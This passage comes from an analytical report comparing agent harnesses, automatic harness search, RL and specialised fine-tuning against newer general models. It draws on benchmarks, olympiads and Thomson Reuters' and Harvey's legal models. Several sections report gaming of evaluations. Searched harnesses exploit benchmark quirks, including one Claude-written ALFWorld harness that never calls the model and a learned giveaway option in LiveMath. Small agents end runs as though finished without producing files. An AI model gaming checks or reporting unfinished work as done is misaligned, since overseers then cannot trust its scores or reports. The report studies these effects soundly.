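Hu and colleagues found a similar pattern on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software faults. They compared a minimal harness with OpenCode, a full coding product. Among DeepSeek models, OpenCode helped the weakest a little, helped those in the middle more, and barely helped the strongest, which scored 34.3% with OpenCode and 33.7% with the minimal harness. Among Qwen models, OpenCode's advantage shrank from 6 points for the weakest to 2.7 for the strongest. With 300 tasks in the sample, those advantages amount to 18 and 8 tasks, which is fairly weak evidence of a trend.

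In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) predicted in advance that better models would depend less on the harness, but found that they did not. GAIA tests general assistants on questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. Starace ran five models in a simple loop and in two harnesses with separate planning steps. The table gives the difference between the best and worst harness for three Claude models, from weakest to strongest.

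| Model | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 points | 26 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 points | 22 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 points | 28 points |

These figures leave out attempts affected by a software fault. When Starace counted those attempts as wrong, Opus's difference on the harder questions fell to 14 points. The simple loop also had different tools, including a browser in place of a search tool, which may explain some of the difference. Models from other companies did not follow the Claude pattern closely. GPT-5.5's difference on the harder questions was only 6 points.

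The studies conflict less if the gain from a harness depends mainly on how often the model already succeeds. Opus answered 56% of the harder GAIA questions in its worst harness, so it had plenty of room to improve, and it was capable enough to use the planning steps. It had little left to gain on easier work. Harness gains may therefore shrink on a given benchmark as models improve, then reappear on harder tasks.

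More software does not always help, however. Hu and colleagues tested two strong models, Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on writing whole programs in ProgramBench, adding components one at a time to a minimal harness. Better file tools raised the models' scores by 4.6 and 3.5 points respectively, and specialised helper agents raised them by 5.9 and 4.5, but general-purpose helper agents lowered both scores. In one case, Qwen with the minimal harness ran the program it was copying 133 times, and its result passed only 25% of the tests. With all the components, it ran the program 43 times and its result passed 68%.

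Very small models need more basic help. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, tested five harnesses, including their own, on models with 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters. In 127 of 357 runs, the agent left none of the required files, and 85 of those runs ended normally, as though the work were finished. On the smallest model, removing one rule that blocked repeated actions cut the average score by 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1. Wang and Huang concluded that they could not tell from four model sizes whether harness effects grow or shrink as models get larger.

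Performance still depended more on which model used the harness than on which model wrote its updates. In Lin and colleagues' study, changing the model that wrote the updates changed the average gain by at most 3.1 points on any benchmark. Even with its least effective updates, the strongest of three agents outscored the weakest with its most effective updates by 18.6 to 35.2 points, depending on the benchmark.

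### Automatic search as an alternative to RL

Several methods now improve prompts or harnesses automatically. GEPA, introduced by Agrawal and colleagues in 2025, has a model examine earlier attempts and revise the prompt. According to the title of their paper, this can outperform RL. Meta-Harness, published by Lee and colleagues in 2026, gives a coding agent the code, scores and working records of earlier harnesses, and the agent writes new ones. The Stanford students used this kind of search to build their legal harness.

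Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, examined where such gains come from. They tested Meta-Harness and two other methods, and divided each gain into three parts:

gain = shortcuts + extra computation + remainder

They measured the effect of shortcuts by disabling any parts of the new harness that exploited quirks of the benchmark and recording how far the score fell. They measured the effect of extra computation by giving the original harness as much computation as the new one used. In the 21 cases with a significant gain, shortcuts accounted for 54% of the gain on average and extra computation for 14%. A real improvement could explain at most the remainder, because the audit may have missed some shortcuts.

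The most extreme shortcut appeared in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. Meta-Harness raised the success rate of a 0.8-billion-parameter model from zero to 100%, but the new harness never called the model. Claude Opus 4.8 had written the harness as a 503-line program that did the tasks by fixed rules, so the improvement came entirely from the stronger model's knowledge.

Testing on new questions does not always expose the problem. In LiveMath, a multiple-choice mathematics test, 21 of the 35 questions used for the search included an option stating that another answer was correct but that a stronger result was provable. That option was right every time, and all three search methods learned to choose it. The same pattern continued in the final test, where the 0.8-billion-parameter model with its new harness correctly answered all 53 questions that included this option, but only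 22 of the other 71.

The results on software faults were better. Most of the gain remained after the audit, although two of the four Meta-Harness versions did worse than the original harness on new tasks.

Letting a model try several times is simpler than searching for a better harness. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, with about the same amount of computation. Three models averaged 68.2% with the original harness, 72.3% when they made five attempts and chose the best themselves, and 67.4% with an automatically revised harness. When the search used one set of tasks and the test used another, the average was 63.2% both before and after the harness was revised. This second test had only 34 tasks, so it could have missed a small gain.

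*Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?* (2026) also found almost no difference on ALFWorld. With equal budgets, the original harness and a GEPA-based prompt search both succeeded 64.2% of the time, compared with 65.7% for a search over the whole harness.

Other results are more favourable. *Self-Harness* (2026) reports improvements on held-out tasks in all nine combinations of model and benchmark. The largest raised GLM-5's score from 44.4% to 85.0% on a set of tasks in simulated everyday apps. However, the method apparently rejected changes that lowered the held-out score, so those tasks were not a fully independent test. Wang and colleagues found large gains on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the agent must discover. When Claude Opus 4.8 could revise its own harness as it played, its score rose from 43.3 to 77.5. These harnesses only had to work for the game in progress, and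 the games gave frequent feedback.

Unlike the Stanford experiment, none of these tests compared search with RL on the same tasks. Mirtaheri and colleagues' test of context against weights also favoured leaving the weights alone, but it stored successful attempts and did not search for a better harness. That test and the Stanford experiment both used 9-billion-parameter models. The evidence is therefore enough to say that changes around a small model can match RL on some tasks, but not that automatic search generally does so. Companies may not have to choose between training a model and changing its harness. *HarnessForge* (2026) improved both together and found that the resulting pair worked much better than mismatched combinations.

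### Missing information or missing ability

A tester can often find out why an agent failed by putting the relevant information directly into its input. If the agent still fails, it lacked the ability to use the information. An agent that then succeeds lacked the information, and if it succeeds only when someone else finds the information, it lacks the ability to look for it.

One task in Lin and colleagues' study is a clear case of missing information, because the agent could already do every step and needed only a reminder. Claude Opus 4.6 left out a filter when it queried a dataset, and scored 0.67. A skill file describing the procedure raised its score to 1.0, and a file written by Qwen3.5-9B, a much weaker model, worked as well as one written by Opus.

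Removing information can lower a model's score. When Hu and colleagues had the harness shorten the record of earlier work on ProgramBench, Qwen3.7-Max read 54% less text and scored 4.9 points lower, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro read 77% less and scored 3.9 points lower. Hu and colleagues suggest that the shorter record left out requirements and details that the models needed later.

In ARC-AGI-3, letting the agent keep and revise notes about each game by itself raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 43.3 to 59.3, but raised GPT-5.6 Terra's only from 21.1 to 25.9. Both models could write down whatever they discovered, so the difference probably comes from how well they discover useful things and act on them. Tools the agents wrote for themselves added another 18 points for Opus and 12 for GPT-5.6 Terra.

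A model can have more trouble finding a document than following it. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four models on a bank's conduct rules. One of them, qwen3.8-flash-next, handled 93.6% of cases correctly in a harness that added a reviewer, but only 82.1% when it had to search for the policy. Another model's results hardly changed between harnesses. This difference between models was not quite statistically significant, but a company that tests a model with the policy in its input may get worse results if it switches to a search tool.

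LAB gives the agent the client's files, so most failures there look like missing ability. However, the agent never sees the grading criteria, and some of them reflect what a law firm partner would expect without saying so. RL and automatic search both use scores based on those criteria, so either could have taught Qwen some of Harvey's unwritten standards. Part of the improvement in the Stanford experiment may therefore come from local information that reached the model through its scores.

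In *MedMeta*, weaker models benefited less from study abstracts when they worked from search results that could include irrelevant papers. Gemma 27B scored 2.58 out of 5 with exactly the right abstracts and 2.31 with ten search results for each sub-question. Gemini Flash 2.5 did equally well both ways.

The researchers then reversed the factual claims in all the right abstracts. All seven models accepted the false evidence, and their scores fell to about 1. Gemini had scored much higher with no documents, so it had relevant knowledge that it did not use to question the abstracts. But its task was to summarise the evidence, and every abstract was false, so the test may have measured instruction-following as much as medical judgement. A model will probably also follow an outdated policy that a company leaves in its files.

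## Comparisons over time: specialised systems and later general models

An adaptation that improves a model today may be of little use next year if the next general model does the same work without it. Olympiads in programming and mathematics provide the best evidence, because they have new problems every year and both specialised and general systems have attempted them. The evidence from medicine and finance is older and weaker.

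### o1-ioi and o3

In 2024 OpenAI adapted its reasoning model o1 for the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares the resulting system, o1-ioi, with o3, a general model that followed a few months later.

OpenAI continued o1's RL on hard programming problems and also wrote a contest strategy by hand:

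1. The software split each problem into its separately scored subtasks, and the model wrote 10,000 programs for each.
2. The model also wrote test inputs, and the software grouped programs that gave identical outputs on all of them.
3. A formula ranked the groups, using weights that OpenAI had tuned on earlier olympiads.
4. The software submitted up to 50 programs per problem, the limit for human contestants, starting with the hardest subtasks.

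o3 had no such strategy. It read each problem whole and wrote 1,024 programs, and OpenAI submitted the 50 on which it had spent the most computation.

| System at IOI 2024 | Submissions per problem | Score out of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi, programs chosen at random | 50 | 156 |
| o1-ioi, programs chosen by the hand-built strategy | 50 | 213 |
| o1-ioi, no selection | 10,000 | 362.14 |
| o3 | 50 | 395.64 |

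A gold medal took about 360 points. The hand-built strategy added 57 points, but o1-ioi still lost about 150 because it could not identify which of its programs were good. Even with perfect selection, it would have scored roughly 362, below o3, so o3 must also have written better programs. o1-ioi competed live, while OpenAI ran o3 after the contest. o3's training data ended before the contest, and OpenAI searched the data for the problems and found none.

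Ratings on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, show how much each part of the specialisation contributed. o1 had a rating of 1673. The extra RL raised it to 1807, rejecting programs that failed the public tests raised it to 2092, and the full strategy raised it to 2214. The extra RL therefore accounted for only 134 of the 541 points gained, and the strategy, including the filtering, accounted for the rest. An early version of o3 reached 2724 without the strategy, a lead of 510 points, which corresponds to winning about 95% of the time under the usual Elo formula.

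o3 had also learned to do part of the strategy's job. For problems where answers were hard to check, it often wrote a slow, simple program and compared its outputs with those of its faster one. OpenAI had not programmed this step, which emerged during RL.

### Hand-built strategies after o3

The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad* reports that OpenAI entered the 2025 informatics olympiad with several general models and simple selection software, without training a model specially for the contest. The best of these models had just reached gold level at the mathematics olympiad, and OpenAI used it unchanged. The system finished sixth against 330 human contestants, whereas o1-ioi had finished in the middle of the field a year earlier.

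However, hand-built strategies remained useful for weaker models. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) sampled a large number of solutions and grouped them by behaviour, much as o1-ioi had done. This brought the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to gold level at the same contest.

Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, then added feedback. Their harness submits ten varied programs per problem in each of five rounds, and the model uses the scores to write better ones. On the IOI 2025 problems, a small specialised model went from 360.6 points after one round to 468.2 after five. A much larger, stronger one gained more from the feedback, going from 343.9 to 502.0.

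At IOI 2026, the team ran a version of the larger model during the contest, unofficially but under the contestants' time and submission limits. It scored 535.4, ahead of the best human score of 498.27. The team had tuned this version for the contest, but the tuning probably mattered little, because five later runs with the standard harness averaged 521.7 and ranged from 495.0 to 545.8. The system also had far more computing power than the contestants, using up to 760 specialised chips while each of them had one computer.

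General models did at least as well on the same problems when they had a good harness. In *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), one session of a model wrote a solution and another reviewed it, and they repeated this until the solution passed every check. GPT-5.6 Sol and the open-weight Kimi K3 both scored all 600 points this way. Codeforces graded these programs outside the live contest, so the comparison with 535.4 is only approximate. Still, the result leaves little reason to think a leading programming system needs specialised weights.

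### The mathematics olympiad

Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes two specialised systems that together scored 28 out of 42, one point short of gold. AlphaProof wrote proofs in Lean, a formal language in which software can check every step. It trained on millions of problems in the weeks before the contest and on variations of the contest problems during it. AlphaGeometry 2 combined a language model with a symbolic engine for geometry. People first had to translate the problems into formal language, and some solutions took up to three days, while students get two sessions of four and a half hours.

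A year later, a version of Google's Gemini scored 35. Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that the model read the original problems and wrote ordinary proofs within the students' time limit. OpenAI's general model also scored 35. The problems change every year, so the rise from 28 to 35 is a rough measure of progress, but the new systems no longer needed translators or days of computing.

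It is less clear how general the winning Gemini was. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) quotes a DeepMind scientist who called it "very close to the main Gemini model". But Luong and Lockhart write that it had additional RL that drew on theorem-proving data, and that it was given a collection of good solutions and tips on olympiad problems. According to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind's Gemini wins Mathematical Olympiad gold using only natural language*, a DeepMind researcher said that a version without the olympiad material and tips got the same score. The standard Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.5% and the winning version scored 83%, so the additional RL and longer thinking time probably made a large difference.

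By 2026, an AI system could get full marks at the maths Olympiad without being built for mathematics. Chen (2026), in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reports that a language model from the Chinese social media company RedNote scored the full 42. Huawei announced the same score for its own system, and GMA Network notes that only seven of the 666 human contestants scored 42.

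A specialised system did worse in the same contest. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, trained two versions of Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3 Ultra to write and check proofs, and ran them together with the original. The system scored 30, one point above the gold threshold, with full marks on four problems and one point on each of Problems 3 and 6. It found the four complete proofs within 76 minutes and its other two submissions within 100 minutes. The remaining hours of search did not raise its score.

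Models below the frontier also failed to solve Problem 3 in *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026), in all eighteen runs and whichever agent harness they used. Claude Fable 5 solved the whole contest in Anthropic's ordinary coding agent, while the weaker GLM 5.2 scored 20.7 in its developer's agent and 32.0 in the AutoFyn harness. The graders differed from the official ones, but both results suggest that the base model was the limiting factor on this problem, since neither proof training nor a better harness was enough to solve it.

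Specialised training still gives an advantage in formal proof when the general model works alone. Zhang and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 solved 112 of the 304 research-level tasks in Lean-Eval, while Seed-Prover, a system trained for Lean, solved 156. GPT-5.6 overtook Seed-Prover, solving 251 tasks, when it ran inside their workflow, which gave it a proof checker, a reviewer and a searchable collection of lemmas from problems already solved.

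### Medicine and finance in 2023

Google's Med-PaLM 2, a version of PaLM 2 fine-tuned for medicine, scored 86.5% in spring 2023 on MedQA, a set of questions like those in the American medical licensing exam. That November, Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft got 90.2% from GPT-4 by changing only how they prompted it. Their method, Medprompt, showed GPT-4 similar questions with worked answers, had it reason in writing, and chose its most common answer over several attempts, with the options in a different order each time.

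GPT-4 had been available since March, so this result, often cited as a newer general model beating a specialist, came from better prompts as well as a different base model. A 2024 result fits that description better. Microsoft researchers found that OpenAI's o1-preview outperformed GPT-4 with Medprompt without needing those prompts. Exam questions now do little to distinguish leading models. The tests by Jeong and in *MedMeta* also showed at most a modest benefit from medical training.

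Bloomberg took a more expensive approach with BloombergGPT, training a 50-billion-parameter model from scratch on 363 billion tokens of financial text and almost as much general text. Xianzhi Li and colleagues later compared its published results with GPT-4's on ConvFinQA, which asks questions about figures in company reports. GPT-4 answered 76% correctly and BloombergGPT 43%, although BloombergGPT was slightly better at recognising names in financial documents. GPT-4 had come out two weeks before Bloomberg's paper, so the specialised model was already behind on this kind of reasoning when the paper appeared.

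The comparison provides little evidence about the value of financial training, because GPT-4 came from a much larger general effort. It also used public tests, which could not show whether Bloomberg's archive would help with the company's own work. The choice between specialised and general models has since become less clear-cut, because developers of general models now buy practice tasks in finance too. A bank that compares its own model with the latest general one is probably comparing two models trained on finance.

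### Specialised systems that have lasted

General models have not replaced chess engines or programs that predict protein structures. A chess engine such as Stockfish examines millions of positions a second on an ordinary computer, using a small network that only evaluates positions. A language model runs a much larger network for every token it writes, so it can examine far fewer positions. It could write and run a chess engine, but a specialised program would still be choosing the moves.

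AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein model, differs from a language model mainly in its data. It takes a protein's sequence of amino acids, together with related sequences, and predicts each atom's position in three dimensions. It learned to do this from structures laboratories had measured over decades, and its design builds in facts about geometry. Text from the internet contains little that would teach this skill. A general agent can call AlphaFold as a tool, so the two are complements.

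Other specialised models remain in use because they are cheaper to run. Meher's conflict classifiers are small enough for a researcher to run over hundreds of thousands of incident reports. The specialised one, ConfliBERT, was pre-trained on only 33 million tokens of conflict text, yet it outperformed the general ModernBERT, which was trained on 2 trillion tokens. Meher did not test a frontier model, which might well have been more accurate but would have cost far more per report.

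Specialised training can reduce the computation a programming model needs to reach a given score. Ficek and colleagues' small model uses 3 billion parameters per token. After specialised training, it scored 48.5% on IOI 2025 with a single attempt per problem, ahead of the 45.5% scored by a general model that uses 55 billion parameters per token and had no such training. Newer general models can narrow this kind of lead. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which also uses about 3 billion parameters per token, scored 40.8%. The specialised model had started from 21.7%, so general progress achieved about 70% of its gain with the same computation per token.

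The olympiad results count against the *ELBench* paper's view that specialised systems keep their advantage longest where answers are easy to check. Software can check programs and Lean proofs, yet general models caught up quickly in both. Developers of general models can also train on automatic checks. Chess and protein structure are checkable too, so their specialised systems have probably lasted for other reasons, namely fast search and an unusual data format.

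### How long a lead lasts

Suppose specialisation adds Δ points once, and general models gain r points a month on the same task. After t months the remaining lead is

lead = Δ − r × t

which reaches zero after Δ/r months. The average lead over that time is Δ/2, so the total benefit is Δ²/(2r) point-months. Doubling the initial lead quadruples the benefit, while doubling the speed of general progress halves it.

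On Codeforces, specialisation put o1-ioi 541 points above o1. OpenAI published o1's rating on 12 September 2024 in *Learning to reason with LLMs*, and *Towards Large Reasoning Models* (2025) dates the announcement of o3 to 20 December, about 3.3 months later. The general models gained 2724 − 1673 = 1,051 points in that time, so

r = 1,051 / 3.3 ≈ 320 points a month

lead time = 541 / 320 ≈ 1.7 months

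The actual lead over OpenAI's own general models lasted the full 3.3 months because progress came in one jump. The public could not use o3 until April 2025, so a company would have had to wait about seven months for it. The formula is therefore best for planning over several releases. It also requires a scale without a nearby ceiling, since gains in percentage scores must shrink as the scores approach 100.

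A company that can repeat its specialisation on each new base model is in a better position. It keeps its lead as long as Δ does not shrink, though it has to pay for the work each time. Thomson Reuters, for instance, has repeatedly changed the base of its own model.

Whether Δ shrinks depends on what the recipe supplies. Ficek and colleagues fine-tuned two Nemotron models on solutions written by stronger general teacher models. The scores are for IOI 2025, with one attempt per problem.

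| Model trained | Teacher and its score | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 55.3% | 21.7% | 46.7% | 25.0 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 55.3% | 45.5% | 50.7% | 5.2 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | GLM-5.2, 66.0% | 45.5% | 59.4% | 13.9 |

With the same teacher, training raised Nano's score by 25 points but the stronger Ultra's by only about 5. Part of the difference may come from lighter training, because Ultra was trained on 478,000 examples once and Nano on 1.2 million three times. But Ultra's score was also already close to its teacher's, and a better teacher more than doubled its gain. In all three cases the trained model still scored below its teacher, so a company that cared only about single-attempt scores would have done better to use GLM-5.2 directly. Repeated feedback from the harness, by contrast, helped the larger model more.

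Adapting a model by training it to imitate general models will probably become less useful as the base model catches up with the models it imitates. Adding checks, feedback or private documents is more likely to stay useful, because a stronger model may use them better.

### Why overtaking does not show that specialisation was useless

o3 had much more training computation than o1. OpenAI's comparison does not separate the effect of that computation from the effect of practice on programming, so part of o3's lead may itself be specialisation. To separate them, OpenAI would have to train a version of o3 without the programming tasks, and apply o1-ioi's extra training and strategy to the full o3. If the second experiment raised the score, specialisation would still be adding something even though a general model had overtaken the original specialist.

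Other results suggest that o3's improvement went beyond contests. It beat o1 by 22.8 points on SWE-bench Verified, where OpenAI used no special strategy, but that benchmark tests software repair, which is still programming. The model that OpenAI used unchanged for both olympiads in 2025 is better evidence of general ability because it did well in two fields. However, success in both fields depends on long chains of reasoning with checkable results, which RL trains models to produce.

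Work on specialised systems can also contribute to later general models. The Gemini version that overtook AlphaProof had trained on theorem-proving data, and o3 learned to do a form of the testing that engineers had built by hand for o1-ioi. Without the specialised projects, the general models might have improved more slowly.

A company deciding whether to specialise cares more about how fast general models improve at its own work than about why they improve. The rate is high for olympiad problems, because olympiads are famous and public and developers have good reason to train for them. It could be close to zero for a laboratory's unusual slides or a firm's internal programming language. A company can estimate the rate by running two successive general models on the same private tasks and dividing the difference in scores by the number of months between their releases.

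## What companies report from training their own models

Thomson Reuters, Harvey and the code-editor company Cursor have each trained an open-weight model for their own products and published results. Their projects are closer to ordinary business use than olympiads are, because the companies had private material, expert staff and paying customers. But the companies profit from good scores, so their results need more checking than academic ones.

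### How Thomson Reuters built Thomson

In August 2026 Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw and the news agency Reuters, published a technical report on Thomson, its model for legal, tax and news work. *Thomson*, by Chen, Parker and colleagues, describes how a team of no more than three dozen engineers and scientists adapted Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, in three months. The final training run took three weeks and cost less than $450,000. The whole effort cost about $40 million, including staff, legal experts, outside firms and earlier experiments. Most of that paid for research and software the company can reuse, but a company starting from nothing would need to budget for more than the final training run.

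The team trained the model in three stages:

1. Value realignment changed how the model handles politically contested subjects. The team found a direction in the model's internal activity that separated prompts that set off the unwanted behaviour from neutral ones, and edited the weights to suppress it. A short round of preference training followed, which shows the model pairs of answers and makes the better one more likely.
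2. Continued pre-training used 200 billion tokens. About a third came from the company's documents, a third from rewritten versions of them, and a third from general text meant to limit forgetting.
3. More preference training and then RL taught the model to do research, use tools, draft and cite. AI judges scored most of the open-ended work, using criteria that legal experts had helped to write.

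Continued pre-training took 54% of the computation and reinforcement learning took nearly all the rest. Value realignment took about 210 chip-hours, compared with almost 88,000 for the later stages.

| | Qwen3.5 | After value realignment | Thomson | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 24 benchmarks | 73.0 | 73.6 | 78.5 | 79.5 |
| Average of 10 legal benchmarks | 73.3 | 72.7 | 78.4 | 78.3 |
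| Political neutrality | 51.5 | 85.3 | 97.3 | 82.8 |
| Long context | 53.0 | 74.6 | 75.3 | 75.2 |
| General factuality | 76.2 | 71.7 | 73.7 | 71.4 |
| Coding | 43.9 | 40.9 | 39.9 | 57.4 |

Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest overall average of the models compared, one point ahead of Thomson. Thomson's gain over Qwen3.5 is less broad than the averages suggest, because two benchmarks supply more than half of it:

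average gain on all 24 benchmarks = 130.8 / 24 ≈ 5.5 points

without political neutrality = (130.8 − 45.8) / 23 ≈ 3.7 points

without long context either = (85.0 − 22.3) / 22 ≈ 2.9 points

Political neutrality alone accounts for 35% of the total. This gain reflects the developer's preferences more than the model's capability, though a company that owns a news agency has good reason to want a neutral model. The gain resembles the large differences in refusals that *ELBench* found between American and Chinese models. It also took little compute, since 34 of the 46 points came from the 210 chip-hours of realignment.

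The gain on long context is harder to explain, because almost all of it came from the same short stage, which the team had not designed to teach the model to read long documents. Qwen3.6-35B, a newer and much smaller Alibaba model, scored 73.8 on these tests without any extra training. Qwen3.5 could therefore probably read long documents already, in which case its low score came from either a habit that the realignment happened to change or a problem in the testing.

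The legal benchmarks are better evidence that training for a field works. Thomson improved on all ten, by 1.6 to 15.1 points, with the largest gain on Harvey's LAB. One of the ten uses questions from the same collection as the company's RL tasks, which could have favoured Thomson, but Thomson gained only 2.5 points on it, so it contributes little to the average gain.

Training also lowered Thomson's coding score by four points and its robustness score from 66.7 to 60.3. The robustness score combines two legal tests. In the first, the model has to notice which facts are missing from a question, and Thomson improved from 52.7 to 57.9. In the second, a user tells the model to draft an argument based on a case that a later court has overruled, and the model should refuse or explain the problem. If the robustness score is a simple average of the two, the share of correct responses on the second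 test fell from about 81% to 63%. It had dropped to about 33% after value realignment, and the later stages recovered only part of the loss. Reducing unwanted refusals about politics may have made the model too willing to comply in general. For a law firm, this could matter more than the lower coding score.

### What each part of the training contributed

Continued pre-training was the most expensive stage, and it helped only when the team combined the new weights with the old ones:

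merged weights = (1 − m) × weights before + m × weights after

Here m is the share given to the newly trained weights. The team had first tried gentler ways to limit forgetting, including LoRA, smaller updates and shorter runs. These preserved more general ability, but the model also learned less about the field. After the later stages, none of these versions did better than a model that had skipped continued pre-training. Training more aggressively on the documents and then keeping a modest share of the weight change worked better on both legal and general tests. Chen and colleagues report this benefit only in standardised units, so it isn't clear how many points the stage added. The ablations also include no comparison between the company's archive and public legal text, which is needed to separate the effect of specialisation from that of local information.

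The preference training in the third stage avoided a problem seen in some RL experiments, where a model gets better at its first attempt but finds fewer solutions over many attempts. On tasks held out from this training, the model's average score rose, as did its best score over up to eight attempts. Eight attempts are too few to settle whether training adds new abilities, but the model had not become narrower in a way that would hamper the later RL.

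Another experiment compared training with spending more computation on each answer. In a method called fusion, a model writes three answers and then combines them into a fourth. On four groups of tests, the results were:

| | One answer | Fusion |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 65.1 | 71.2 |
| Thomson | 71.9 | 73.9 |

Fusion gave Qwen3.5 about 90% of the improvement that training did, without changing its weights. The base model could therefore already produce most of what the better answers contained, though not reliably in one attempt. Chen and colleagues focus on cost and conclude that training is the better choice, because fusion costs about four times as much per request. Both conclusions are reasonable. The benefit of training may also be smaller than it appears in the table, where Qwen3.5 scored about three and five points lower on two of the four groups than it did in the main comparison.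 Thomson's scores were the same in both.

### Citations and the company's databases

Kardos-Nyheim (2026), in *How we built Thomson*, emphasizes citations most. He founded the start-up whose team built the model, and he argues that general AI development will make capability abundant but leave reliability scarce. In a test on legal research, Thomson scored 0.83 for factuality, the share of claims that the cited sources support, while two leading general models scored 0.65 and 0.68. However, Thomson searched Westlaw and the company's other legal material, while the general models had only the open web. LawNext, a legal technology news site, objected that the comparison was "less a test of the models" than of their sources.

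The technical report includes the fairer comparison, in which every model used the same research software and databases.

| Model, legal research | Factuality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, before training | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Thomson | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.75 | 0.86 |

Qwen3.5's citations were as good as Thomson's, although it had none of the company's training. The difference of 0.02 is probably noise, because the test had only about 50 questions. Training did not improve factuality in tax or journalism either, but it raised completeness from 0.63 to 0.75 in tax and from 0.61 to 0.69 in journalism. The citation advantage that Kardos-Nyheim describes therefore seems to come from the databases, and perhaps from the choice of base model. The databases count as local information in this report, since most of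 their content is not on the public web.

When LawNext asked about equal access, the company replied that four models using its content scored between 0.81 and 0.91 overall. Thomson scored 0.89, so at least one general model did better.

Results were more mixed in a blind study where 35 attorney editors compared answers to 3,035 requests they had written themselves. On legal requests, they preferred Thomson with its databases to each of five general models with web search, in 54% to 64% of comparisons. They rated its answers as more complete and more useful, but about equal in legal soundness. Thomson's lead was smaller on general requests, where the editors preferred it to GPT-5.6 Terra in only 43% of comparisons and preferred Terra in 40%.

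The databases may not explain that preference. On legal requests, the editors split almost evenly between the full system and Thomson without tools, 41% to 40%. They preferred the full system to a version that could search only Reuters news by 57% to 24%. Perhaps the news search led the model to irrelevant articles. The editors also judged each answer as a whole and may not have checked every citation, so they could have missed the kind of error the factuality test counts.

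### Training compared with a newer base model

Thomson Reuters could have reached a similar average on the ten legal benchmarks by waiting for a better general model. Its training project raised Qwen3.5's average by five points, and the resulting model, Thomson, averaged 78.4. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, two months before the technical report, averaged 78.1 without any training by the company.

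The small version of Thomson shows how fast base models improve. It started from Qwen3.6-35B, which is a generation newer than Qwen3.5-397B but has less than a tenth of the parameters. Before any legal training, the small model averaged 72.7 on the legal benchmarks and the large one 73.3. Training added 2.5 points to the small model and 5.1 to the large one. This hints that specialised training helps more capable models more, but the base models came from different generations and the small one skipped one round of preference training.

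Thomson Reuters has responded by treating the base model as replaceable. It has changed the base many times, and Kardos-Nyheim expects to keep changing it as open-weight models improve. By the lead-time rule, this can preserve an advantage as long as the company's training still improves each new base. Nobody has published results from applying that training to GLM-5.2, which would show whether it does. The Thomson model went into use in August 2026 for tasks such as reviewing large sets of documents. LawNext reports that the company planned to extend it across its legal and tax products over the following year.

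Kardos-Nyheim also argues that Thomson has room to improve because it has used less than 10% of its content in continued pre-training. This is true, but the unused material may be less useful because the team tried to select the best 200 billion tokens from a pool of more than 19 trillion public and private ones.

### Harvey's Tenet

Harvey announced its first trained model, Tenet, in August 2026. According to the *Tenet Research Preview*, Harvey and the AI infrastructure company Fireworks used RL to train a rank-64 LoRA add-on to Kimi K3. The training set held about 1,750 task environments built like those in LAB. The model attempted each task eight times, and an older Kimi model graded the attempts. The reward combined the share of criteria met with the number of legal issues solved, and added a bonus for a perfect score. A smaller term favoured shorter documents.

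Harvey's training used about 150 chips over two months. If the chips ran continuously at the roughly $5 per chip per hour that Thomson's figures imply, they cost about $1.1 million. This is only a rough estimate, because Harvey used a newer type of chip and did not publish its costs.

Fireworks gives most of the exact scores.

| Benchmark | Kimi K3 | Tenet |
|---|---|---|
| LAB, all-pass rate | 10.8% | 19.7% |
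| LAB: Contracts, all-pass rate | 9.3% | 11.3% |
| APEX Agents, corporate law | 58.8% | 74.0% |
| Redline Bench, contract negotiation | 49.3% | 55.5% |
| PRBench, hard questions | 36.0% | 36.8% |

The nine-point gain on LAB means that Tenet completes almost twice as many tasks as Kimi K3, or about 11 more if the test used the same 120 private tasks as Vals AI's version. Vals AI ran Kimi K3, while Harvey ran Tenet itself and added one tool to the standard harness. On LAB: Contracts, which has 50 test tasks, two points equal one task.

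A small improvement in a model's work can double its all-pass rate. Harvey's training tasks have 50 criteria on average. If a model met each one independently, raising its success rate on a single criterion from about 95.6% to 96.8% would lift the all-pass rate from 10.8% to 19.7%. In practice, failures cluster in some tasks, so these per-criterion figures are not Tenet's actual rates. The higher all-pass rate is still valuable to a lawyer, who can use a complete document without correcting it. It also lowered the cost per completed task from about $52 to $30, even though the cost per attempted task rose from $5.62 to $5.92.

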